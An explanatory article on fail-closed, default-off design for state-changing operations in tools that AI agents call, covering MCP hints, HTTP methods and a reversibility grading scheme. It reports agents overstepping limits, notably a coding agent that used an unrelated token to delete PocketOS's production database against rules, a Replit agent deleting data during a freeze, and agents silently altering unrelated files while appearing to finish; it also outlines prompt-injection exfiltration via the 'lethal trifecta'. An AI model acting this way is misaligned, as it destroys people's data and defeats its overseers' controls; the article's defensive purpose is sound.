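# Fail-Closed Defaults for State-Changing Operations in Interfaces That Software Agents Call

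## What state-changing operations, software agents and fail-closed defaults are

A state-changing operation, or write, is a call that alters something outside the program making it, such as a database record, a user's permissions, an account balance or someone else's inbox. A read fetches information without changing anything. Software agents, which are programs that choose their own calls to complete a task, now make both kinds of call. Under a fail-closed default, the system refuses a write unless someone has allowed it, and also refuses when it cannot find out whether anyone has. The idea dates from the 1960s. Much of the difficulty in applying it today comes from agents that start on a timer or in response to an event, when nobody is there to answer a question.

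### Agents, tools and servers

A language model on its own only produces text. If a shopkeeper asks it to refund an order, it can list the steps, but the shopkeeper has to carry them out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands. An agent can carry out the steps itself because it has tools. A tool is an operation that the model can call, with a name, a description and arguments. The software around the model sends the call and returns the result.

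*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, sorts them by their direct impact into perception, reasoning and action. Perception and reasoning tools read or compute, and action tools write. The study also separates tools with a narrow reach, such as one action through one API (application programming interface, the set of calls a system accepts from other programs), from general ones, such as control of a web browser. Writes are harder to block in general tools because the same tool can both read and write. A browser tool can open a page or press the delete button on it, and the tool's name doesn't show which it will do.

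All the tools in that study follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that was last revised on 28 July 2026. In MCP, a server is a small program that offers tools, and a client connects to a server and sends it calls. Clients are part of a host, the application that the user runs. According to the MCP architecture page, the host is responsible for connection permissions, consent requirements and the user's authorisation decisions.

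Before a tool call, the client may query the server for the features it supports. The server lists its tools, each with a unique name and a schema, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires. The model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. Then the client sends the call and the server executes it.

No step in this sequence requires a person. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them automatically. It adds that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call. In Internet standards, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that allows exceptions, unlike MUST, which marks a requirement, so an application can conform to the protocol without a human in the loop. Servers can also attach hints that label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the maintainers stress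 on the Model Context Protocol blog that the hints enforce nothing.

A small example will make the rest easier to follow. A shop runs an order interface with six tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| find_orders | Looks up orders and the customers who placed them |
| export_report | Produces a file of order data |
| update_address | Replaces a customer's delivery address |
| issue_refund | Sends money back to a customer |
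| send_email | Sends a message to a customer |
| delete_customer | Removes a customer's record |

The first tool is a read, and the last four are plainly writes. export_report is harder to classify because it alters no order but creates a file of customer data. Whether that counts as a change outside the caller depends on where the file goes.

### Safe and idempotent methods

The Web has long formally distinguished reads from writes. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to make requests to web servers, gives every request a method, such as GET or DELETE, that indicates what the caller wants. *RFC 9110*, the 2022 standard that defines these methods, classes a method as safe if its semantics are "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server. GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE are safe, while POST, PUT and DELETE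 are not.

The definition concerns what the client asked for, so a safe request may still have effects. Most servers log every request, and the log can in principle fill the disk and crash the server. Following an advertisement's link often charges the advertiser. Neither effect makes the request unsafe, because the client did not ask for it and cannot be held accountable for it. Likewise, find_orders is still a read even if the shop logs every search.

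A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. The safe methods are all idempotent, as are DELETE and PUT, which replaces a resource with the version in the request. Idempotence matters when a connection drops and the client must decide whether to resend the request. In the shop, calling issue_refund twice can pay the customer twice. An idempotent operation can still be harmful. Calling delete_customer twice on the same record does no more than calling it once, but a single call may be disastrous.

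*RFC 9110* separates safe from unsafe methods so that automated programs can work "without fear of causing harm". These programs include spiders, which follow links from page to page to build a search engine's index, and caches that fetch pages ahead of time to reduce waiting. The separation also lets a client limit its automatic use of unsafe methods while it processes content it has no reason to trust. An agent that reads customers' e-mails and then chooses its next call is such a client, although the standard was written with browsers and crawlers in mind.

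A badly built server can delete things in response to a GET request, even though HTTP defines GET as a safe method. *RFC 9110* gives the example of editing software that puts the action in the address, as in "page?do=delete". Under the standard, if the action is unsafe, the resource owner MUST disable it for requests that use a safe method.

The HTTP method can also make a read look like a write. Developers often send a long search by POST because the search terms do not fit in an address. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method for this case that carries content to the server, as POST does, but is safe and idempotent. MCP does not use HTTP methods to tell its tools apart. It builds on JSON-RPC, a format in which the caller names the operation inside the message. A filter that sorts traffic by HTTP method therefore cannot distinguish find_orders from delete_customer,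 so whoever builds the shop's server has to classify each tool as a read or a write.

### The Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that people installed on their own computers to make pages load faster. It did this partly by prefetching, or requesting the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Within two days, users of Backpack, a web application for keeping notes and lists made by the software company 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. The company's post, Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), blamed links with labels such as "delete this". The accelerator had fetched them along with all the others, and Backpack had deleted the pages in response.

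Two protections that web developers relied on did not prevent the deletion. Requiring a login did not help, because the accelerator ran on the user's machine and had access to the same pages as the logged-in user. The "Are you sure?" box was JavaScript in the page, and the accelerator ignored it. The server itself asked for no confirmation, so the request alone was enough to cause the deletion.

It is uncertain how often this happened. 37signals made the diagnosis itself, and the 225 comments under the post contain both support and doubt. One reader blamed the program for deleting important sales leads from his company's database. Another tested it on administration pages with delete links and lost nothing, and a third suspected a caching fault that showed one user a page meant for another. Deaton (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, quoted Google's help page to WordPress developers. By October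 2005 that page described a more cautious program that skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark, which amounts to guessing which links might trigger an action.

The trouble was foreseeable. In April 2002 Larry Masinter had written on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list that servers should expect crawlers and "cache warmers" to prefetch whatever GET offered. But the HTTP standard then in force specified only that GET SHOULD NOT take any action other than retrieval, and Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that this wording permits exceptions. In the comments, David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that many developers had considered a login a good enough reason for an exception, since a login had always meant a human user, and that Google had ignored how people actually built things. Other commenters replied that a site which deletes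 on GET is broken whoever visits it.

Hansson's argument does not help anyone who builds an interface today, although he was right about the habits of 2005. It assumes that only people get past a login, but agents routinely do so with credentials their owners give them. The current standard's MUST places the duty on the owner of the resource, where it can do some good, because the server receives the call whether or not the client shows a confirmation box.

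### Default off and fail closed

Thirty years before the accelerator, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. A system that follows this principle denies access by default and lists the conditions for granting it, rather than granting access by default and listing the exceptions.

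Their argument for it is mostly about mistakes. In a large system nobody considers every object properly, and it is safer to refuse access to the ones that were overlooked. Mistakes are also easier to notice when the default is refusal. Suppose the shop's programmer adds a new tool and forgets to classify it. If the server works from a list of permitted tools, the agent's first call fails, somebody complains, and the programmer fixes the list that afternoon. If it works from a list of forbidden tools, the call succeeds and normal use gives no sign of the mistake.

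The argument assumes that denying access is itself safe, as Massacci, of the University of Trento, points out. This is often true, but not always. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. If that door stayed locked during a fire, it could trap people inside.

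Massacci also notes that Smith's 2012 revision of the principles renamed this one "Deny by default". The new name is clearer, but it describes only one of two rules that people tend to confuse. Default off means that the server refuses a write until someone has given explicit permission, called a grant. Fail closed means that the server refuses a write when a check is missing, broken or unanswered. A server can follow either rule without the other, as the shop's refunds show.

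| Design | Nobody has granted refunds | The check gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default off and fail closed | No payment | No payment |
| Default off only | No payment | Payment |
| Fail closed only | Payment | No payment |
| Neither | Payment | Payment |

"Default off only" usually begins with code that looks sensible. The server checks with a permission service whether the agent has a grant for refunds. A developer worries that the service may be slow, so the server lets the call through after three seconds without a reply to keep the shop working. When the permission service replies in time, the design looks strict, and every test with a missing grant passes. But an outage of the service allows every write, including those that nobody ever granted.

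In the "fail closed only" design, refunds need no grant. The server consults a fraud-checking service before each payment and pays unless the service flags the order. If the service is down, the server pays nothing, so the design works well in an outage. But when the service is running, the agent can refund any order that isn't flagged, whether or not the shop meant to give it that power.

Requiring a person's approval is also a check. If a refund needs a clerk's approval and the clerk never replies, a fail-closed server treats the silence as a refusal. A server that approves the refund after ten minutes without a reply has failed open, even though no component has broken.

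### Callers with nobody present

A run is unattended when a timer, an event or another program starts it and no person is present to answer a question. In the simplest case, a scheduler starts the agent at a fixed hour. An event can start it through a webhook, which is a request that one system sends to another when something happens. For example, a payment company's notice of a disputed charge can start a shop's agent. Any other program with the right credentials can start the agent through its API, perhaps as one step in a longer chain of jobs. Another agent can also hand it a task, in which case the "user" it takes instructions from is software. The situation is much the same when a clerk starts a long job and goes home, because nobody is present when the write happens.

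To a server, an unattended call can look like any other. The required fields of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) request describe the client software and its capabilities. According to the MCP architecture page, a client can declare a capability called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question through the client. This declaration shows that the client can display a question, but not whether a user is present to answer it.

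During the day, a clerk in the shop asks the agent about a late parcel. The agent finds the order and proposes a refund, and the clerk checks the amount before any money moves. At 02:00 a timer starts the same agent, with the same six tools but no clerk, to clean up the customer records and settle the pending refunds. It finds two customers with the same surname and address and guesses that one is a duplicate, though they may be a mother and daughter. The clerk would have known or checked. If the clerk's review was the only check, delete_customer runs on that guess. If the server is default off and fail closed, and nobody has granted the night run write access, it blocks the deletion and also delays the pending refunds until morning.

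## Why write operations should start switched off, and when they should not

The shop is fictional, but a similar mistake happened at PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. Nobody had given the agent permission to delete anything, but it found a credential that already allowed deletion.

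### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder published his account about 30 hours afterwards, before he knew whether he would get the data back. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. He gives these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing.
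2. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking, chose to fix it by deleting a volume. A volume is a unit of disk storage, in this case at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.
3. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an API. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request, volumeDelete, with the token and the volume's identifier.
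5. Railway's server asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume. PocketOS's live data was on it, and so were the backups.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. His newest usable backup was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

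Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms most of this. The token was valid, and the API deleted the volume at once and offered no way to undo the deletion. Railway's web dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but the agent called an older part of the API that didn't.

The two accounts differ about tokens and backups. Crane writes that every Railway token has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but that Crane's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the token screen did not make the choice obvious. None of the tokens he lists is limited to particular operations, such as changing domains, the only operation Crane wanted. On backups, Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says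 the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer. He does not say which copy was used for the recovery.

Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to review its token screen. The delays make a deletion easier to reverse, but they don't switch the operation off. An agent with the same token could still schedule a deletion, and somebody would have to notice within two days to stop it.

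Crane also emphasizes the agent's "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the call. The token and the request are better evidence, and both sides agree on those.

### Other cases, and what the counts can show

In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). The agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records, according to an AI Incident Database entry cited in *SNARE* (2026).

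In September 2026, a developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar reported the claim in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, but the Reddit post has since disappeared.

In autumn 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*. A newspaper's unnamed sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production company's server. TV4 disputes this and blames human factors and a failed backup, though its programme director did not rule out AI entirely, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

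*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed 547 reported incidents with coding assistants and rated 326 of them, nearly 60%, as high or critical. Data loss occurred in 31.1%. People rarely report agents that worked correctly or mistakes that took a minute to fix, so these percentages don't measure how often writes go wrong.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) comes closer to measuring a rate because it set agents a series of tasks and counted how often they overstepped. In file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases, often while appearing to finish the job properly. That figure is the test's worst result, not a typical one, and many of those changes would do little harm. Still, the finding shows that a completed task is poor evidence that the agent changed only what it should have.

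### Why the default matters

PocketOS had rules against this sort of action. Crane says the agent broke both those rules and Cursor's built-in instructions. A rule in a prompt is text that the model reads along with the task, the error messages and the contents of files. It can make a call less likely but can't block it, because nothing between the model and the API checks the call against the rule.

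The rule that the agent quoted afterwards was also too narrow. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a version-control program, but didn't mention storage volumes. Whoever writes such a rule has to think of every dangerous operation in advance, which is the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in lists of exclusions. Crane has an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers, but he's right to conclude that the API, the tokens and the code that handles deletions have to enforce the limit.

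An agent's speed makes its mistakes worse. If the Reddit claim is true, Claude Code deleted about 470 files a second, and a developer would have lost thousands before finishing the first line of output. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can do more damage as it tries to repair the first error. He bases this on his experience running a hosting company and gives no measurements. A refusal by the server works in both cases because it doesn't depend on how quickly anybody reacts.

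If an interface instead leaves writes on and offers an optional safe mode, most agents will probably run without it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode for agents. Many of the others presumably want the agent to change things, and some may not know that the mode exists. The PocketOS token shows the same pattern, since by Abdelwahab's own account the easiest path through the token screen gave more access than the job needed.

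### The expected-loss sum

Whether it pays to check writes depends on how often they go wrong and what a mistake costs. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 writes a month, one in 2,000 is wrong, and each wrong one loses $20,000. These figures are illustrative. The expected loss is

1,000 × 1/2,000 × $20,000 = $10,000 a month.

Suppose a clerk who costs $40 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each write. The checks take 30,000 seconds a month, or about 8.3 hours, and cost about $333. If the clerk catches every mistake, the shop spends $333 to save $10,000.

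The same comparison works for a single write. Let *p* be the chance that the write is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of wrong writes that the check catches, and *c* the cost of one check. Checking pays when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

Here the left side is $10 and the right side is 33 cents. The number of writes cancels out because it raises the losses and the cost of checking in the same proportion, so a busy shop has no more reason to skip the check than a quiet one.

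The margin is 30 to one, so an assumption has to be badly wrong to reverse the result. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption while holding the others fixed.

| Assumption | In the example | Checking stops paying when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 2,000 | Below 1 in 60,000 |
| Loss per error | $20,000 | Below about $667 |
| Time per check | 30 seconds | Above 15 minutes |
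| Share of errors caught | All | Below about 1 in 30 |
| Cost of delay per write | Nothing | Above about $9.67 |

The loss per error is the factor most likely to reverse this conclusion. A wrong delivery address might cost the shop $15 to fix. At the same error rate, 1,000 address changes a month would lose the shop $7.50, and checking them would still cost $333. A reliable way to undo mistakes also reduces the loss per error. If restoring a deleted record takes $200 of somebody's time and nothing else is lost, the expected loss falls from $10,000 a month to $100, and checking every deletion costs more than it saves.

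Delay matters most at night. The clerk may need only 30 seconds, but if a write at 02:00 has to wait until 09:00, the shop also bears the cost of a seven-hour delay. That cost may be next to nothing for a refund, but it could easily exceed $9.67 for an order that has to leave the warehouse by 06:00.

The sum also doesn't account for how widely errors can vary in cost around the $20,000 average. A hundred errors could have that average if 99 of them cost $100 each and one cost just under $2 million. A shop that wouldn't survive the $2 million error should spend more on protection than the expected loss alone would justify.

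An average across tools also hides how much their risks differ. If deletions and refunds make up 50 of the 1,000 writes and carry nearly all the risk, the owner can check only those, for about $17 a month, and let the agent do the other 950 without asking.

### Objections

People use agents to get work done, and an agent that can't write can do little more than search, so default off would be a serious drawback if it meant the agent could never write. Under the rule as defined here, the owner can grant permission for address changes once, and the agent can then make hundreds of them. The checking in the sum above is the most demanding way to apply the rule, and most writes won't need it. The owner still has to set up the grants, and some jobs will fail at first because nobody thought of a permission they need. This will feel like a lot of effort to someone who installed the agent to avoid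 this kind of work.

A harder problem is that operators may grant everything on the first day, especially if the agent stops six times an hour to ask for access. A commenter under the Tom's Hardware article describes developers who set their agents to confirm everything automatically so that the agents can work without input. After a blanket grant, default off protects only tools that the builder adds later, and only if the grant doesn't cover them too. The builder can make blanket grants less likely by offering narrow ones and making those the easiest to give. Crane wanted a token for managing domains. If Railway's screen had offered one first, he would have had no reason to take anything broader.

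Others say that confirmation is the wrong tool and that a sandbox works better. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, while companies adopting the protocol want tools to carry more information about risk, which clients can use to decide when to ask for confirmation.

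The sandboxing side has a good case. A sandbox works when nobody is present, and nobody can click through it out of habit. In the PocketOS incident, a sandbox that hid the unrelated file or blocked access to Railway's API would have prevented the deletion. There is also evidence against relying on people's judgement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reported incidents and exploits involving files and concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call will do to a file system.

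The same study also shows the limits of a sandbox. Harm outside the agent's project, such as damage to system files or leaked secrets, occurred in 42% of the reports. A sandbox that confined the agent to its project might have prevented much of that, but it would have done little in the remaining 58%, where the agent damaged files it was supposed to work on. Agents also have legitimate reasons to reach outside a project, such as installing software, so a sandbox has to allow some outside access.

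The shop's issue_refund operation exists to send money out of the shop, so a sandbox has to let the call through. The sandbox has no way to check whether the customer deserves the refund. The shop therefore needs both a sandbox, to keep the agent away from systems it doesn't need, and a check on the writes the sandbox allows.

Neither method replaces the default. If nobody has granted permission for refunds, the server refuses the call without giving the agent's operator a prompt to click through. Prisma, a database software company, makes a similar argument for its own product in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*. It holds that a better warning isn't enough and that the system should make the catastrophic action impossible to start. Earlier versions of its software already refuse the most destructive commands from agents they detect until a person consents. But an agent that the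 software fails to detect can still run those commands, whereas a default-off design would refuse them from every caller without a grant.

### What official guidance recommends

National cyber agencies favor restricting access. The fullest guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts over 100 recommendations in the guidance's 30 pages.

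Several recommendations from cybersecurity agencies apply directly to write operations. The agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes a call for "centralized policy decision points for each action", meaning one service decides whether each action may go ahead. InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) reports that the guidance also calls for temporary credentials and human approval of high-impact actions. By contrast, PocketOS had a long-lived token with access to its whole account, and Railway's API required no approval.

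In August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre repeated much of this advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency urged sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls together, so it did not choose between sandboxing and confirmation.

The joint guidance comes close to recommending that write operations start switched off, but it allows other designs. A company could avoid broad access by giving its agent a small set of write operations from the start, without anyone deciding on each one. A server that consults a central service about every action can still fail open when that service doesn't answer.

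The agencies tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. This supports refusing most writes, but resilience sometimes depends on a write going through.

### When refusing a write is the dangerous outcome

Refusing a write is safe when the delay makes nothing worse. The shop can tolerate a duplicate customer record for a month. But some systems deteriorate or stay exposed until somebody acts, and refusing a write to one of them is like keeping Massacci's emergency exit locked during a fire.

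Backups are the easiest case to miss. A nightly backup writes a new copy of the data and often deletes an old one to make room. If the server refuses the job because nobody gave it permission, the shop opens as usual the next morning. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice a wrongful refusal because somebody would complain, but no customer complains about a missing backup. The shop finds out only when something else destroys the data, and then it cannot restore any orders placed since the last successful backup. Whoever or whatever deleted the edit of TV4's lost season, the failed backup made the loss permanent.

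It helps to split the backup job into creating copies and deleting them. The owner can permanently allow the program to create new copies, provided that it stores them away from the original and cannot overwrite earlier ones, and can leave deletion switched off. Without deletions, the disk eventually fills up and the backups stop, so the server also has to warn somebody well before then.

A website proves its identity to browsers and other programs with a certificate that expires on a fixed date. If the server refuses the renewal, nothing changes until that date, when browsers start warning customers away and other programs stop connecting. The shop's permission service may also depend on a certificate. If that one expires, the order server can't connect to the permission service, so it fails closed and refuses every write. If the renewal needs permission from the same service, the server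 refuses that too, and the system can't recover without a person. Renewal must therefore not depend on anything that stops working when the certificate expires.

A leaked key is more urgent. Suppose someone accidentally publishes the key that the shop uses to send payments. Revoking the key, which means telling the payment company to stop accepting it, is a write, so refusing that write leaves a thief with access. Say a thief costs the shop $1,000 an hour, nobody will see the alert for seven hours, and revoking the key costs $200 in interrupted orders whether or not it has leaked. Revoking it at once is then better than waiting for a clerk to confirm the leak if the chance of a leak is above 200/7,000, or about 3%.

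But if any warning message can trigger revocation, an attacker can stop the shop's payments by sending false warnings. Creating a replacement key carries a different risk because it grants new access. The owner might let the security program revoke one named key without approval but require a person to issue the replacement.

None of these jobs needs an agent to make the decision. Backups and renewals follow the same steps every time, so a fixed script with permission for only those steps can do them. The joint guidance advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since the alternatives may carry less risk. Revocation takes more judgement about when to act, but the action itself can also follow fixed steps.

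The owner has to name these exceptions in advance and keep the grants where the server can read them during an outage. The server should raise an alarm if it refuses one of the named writes. The owner must not let the agent claim an exception by calling a write urgent or protective. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes an example from the guidance in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables its security updates to avoid restarts. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the volume in an attempt to repair a fault.

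## Listing the operations and grading how far each can be undone

An owner can't grant or refuse an operation without knowing that it exists. A list of PocketOS's possible deletions based on Railway's dashboard would have missed the older API call that the agent used. The owner's list has to cover every route by which a program can change something, including old API versions and direct access to the database. Each entry also needs a grade for how far someone can undo it, because a deletion that a clerk can reverse in a minute needs less protection than one that nobody can reverse.

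### Finding the writes

A client can get a first version of the list by asking an MCP server for its tools and their arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to return different tools to different callers, for example by leaving out the ones a caller has no permission to use. A list made with a clerk's credentials could therefore omit delete_customer. The builder should ask with the most powerful credentials that an agent could obtain, which at PocketOS meant a token in an unrelated file. The tools can also change later. The protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that servers announce changes, so someone has to repeat the request now and then and compare the results.

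Some writes on the list will look like reads. In SQL, a database query that begins with SELECT normally fetches rows, but it can also call a stored function that changes data. For example, "SELECT close_account(42)" may close an account. In *Can You Undo It?*, a study of how to grade agents' actions, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) therefore don't accept the opening word as evidence that a query only reads.

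Optional arguments can also make a seemingly read-only tool write data. The tool browser_find searches a web page but has an option to save its output to a named file. When Waghmare and Sufi used an AI assistant to help grade tools, the assistant missed this option and recommended the grade for tools with no effect. A builder has to read every argument, including those that most callers leave out.

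Other reads trigger actions elsewhere, such as opening a message, which may send its author a receipt. Waghmare and Sufi grade a change by how far someone can restore the data, and they don't raise the grade for an incidental notification. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification would grade many tools higher. It still makes sense to list the notification and who receives it, since an alert to the shop's own staff matters less than one to a customer.

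Fetching a web page can also send data out, because the address goes to whoever runs the site. If an agent that has just read a customer's record puts the customer's phone number in the address, that person or company receives the number, even if the fetch changes nothing on the site.

### What MCP's hints tell a client

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. Its maintainers link each hint to a decision a client can make.

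| Hint | What it describes | Default | What a client can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing in its environment | No | Whether to skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or replace something, not only add to it | Yes | Whether to show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | No | Whether to retry after a failure |
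| openWorldHint | The tool deals with systems or people outside a closed environment | Yes | Whether to treat the output as untrusted |

The destructive hint matters only for tools that aren't read-only. A tool with no hints counts as a write that may destroy something, may do more harm if repeated, and interacts with external systems.

These defaults are pessimistic for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions. If a developer forgets the hints on find_orders, the client asks the shop a needless question. With the opposite defaults, forgetting the hints on delete_customer would let deletions through without any question. However, the protection depends on the client. The maintainers report that many servers provide no hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

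A malicious server can also label its file-deleting tool as read-only, and a client that trusts the label will skip the check that might have stopped the deletion. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The reference for MCP's C# library, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's hints.

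A client could reasonably make one exception and act on an unknown server's label only when it marks a tool as destructive. If that label is wrong, the user answers one unnecessary confirmation prompt. But the client must still distinguish trusted servers from unknown ones, and most clients treat every installed server as trusted, whether the company built it or someone downloaded it on a whim.

An accurate hint can still mislead because it covers the whole tool rather than each call. A file tool that can read or delete has to carry the destructive label even when the agent only uses it to read. The hints also don't indicate whether an operation can be undone. Moving a file to the trash and erasing it permanently may both count as destructive. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post describes a suggested reversibleHint that would tell them apart.

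None of the proposals for new hints has reached the specification. In March 2026 the maintainers counted five proposals for new hints or closely related features, and an interest group then took up the subject. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, first published on 20 April, lists four draft proposals under discussion. One of them, Tool Resolution, would let a client ask the server about a specific call before making it, which could help with tools that both read and delete. Another would label the sensitivity of data. The group can only make recommendations, and the July revision's list of changes, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), contains no new hint. For now, a builder who wants to record whether a change can be undone has to do it outside the standard hints.

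### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi, who work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, published their scheme as a preprint in November 2026. It has five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify someone |
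| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An operation is R1 only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can already restore that state without help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a customer isn't R1, even if the shop's log has every detail of that customer, because the agent has no tool for creating customers.

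The scheme always grades sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead sorts actions into four classes and treats a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction can fix a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo giving one customer another customer's address. A server usually can't distinguish these cases before sending, so R4 is the safer grade. The paper also uses "idempotent" only for actions that change nothing, which is narrower than the HTTP meaning.

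The classes don't measure how much harm a mistake causes. Permanently deleting a worthless test record is R4, while a change that the agent can fully undo may still take the shop offline for an afternoon. The owner therefore still needs to estimate the loss, as in the expected-loss sum.

Any call that the scheme doesn't recognise gets R4, unless it is to a tool whose hints come from a trusted server. Such a tool gets R0 if it is read-only. Otherwise, it gets R4 if it reaches outside a closed environment, R3 if it stays inside one but is destructive, and R1 if it stays inside and isn't destructive. Missing hints take MCP's defaults, so a trusted server's tool with no hints also gets R4.

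A tool's name often covers calls with different effects, so the name alone is not enough to grade them. Waghmare and Sufi first grade each tool by the broadest effect it can have, then add rules that lower the grade for particular arguments. For example, a file-editing tool might drop to R0 when its arguments limit it to previewing the edit. The software tries the rules in order and applies the first match. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the original grade stands.

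A lowering rule should describe the safe form exactly. A rule that lowers the grade of any SQL query without the word DELETE would also lower the grade of "SELECT close_account(42)" and every dangerous command its author forgot. Lists of exclusions have this weakness, and a lowering rule can reintroduce it even when the default grade is strict.

An owner can also change a grade for a particular system by recording a reason, but can't lower the grade of a disclosure. A saved copy can lower a change's grade to R1 if the system confirms before the call that the copy exists. If the save fails, the old grade applies. The grading software doesn't make the copy or check that restoring it would work. In the paper's recovery tests, the documented way to undo a Git commit failed to restore an unfinished merge, so one of its R1 labels needed an extra condition.

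What the agent has already done in a session can matter as much as the call's arguments. The MCP maintainers cite Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or a calendar event can get it to read private data and send it out. A search tool that is harmless alone can supply one of the three. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises a call's grade to R4 if the call could send data out and the agent has already read data in the same session, unless the owner has approved every destination.

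### What the registry and the review can show

Waghmare and Sufi used the scheme to grade 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They graded 333 of the tools R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 (57%) R4. These labels are drafts, written and checked with help from AI. They describe the available tools and don't show how often agents make irreversible changes.

The authors found comparable MCP hints for 481 of the tools, converted them into classes by the method above, and compared the results with their own labels. The two differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. Eighteen tools are listed as R2 in the registry. Of these, 13 had comparable hints, and all 13 differed because no combination of hints produces R2.

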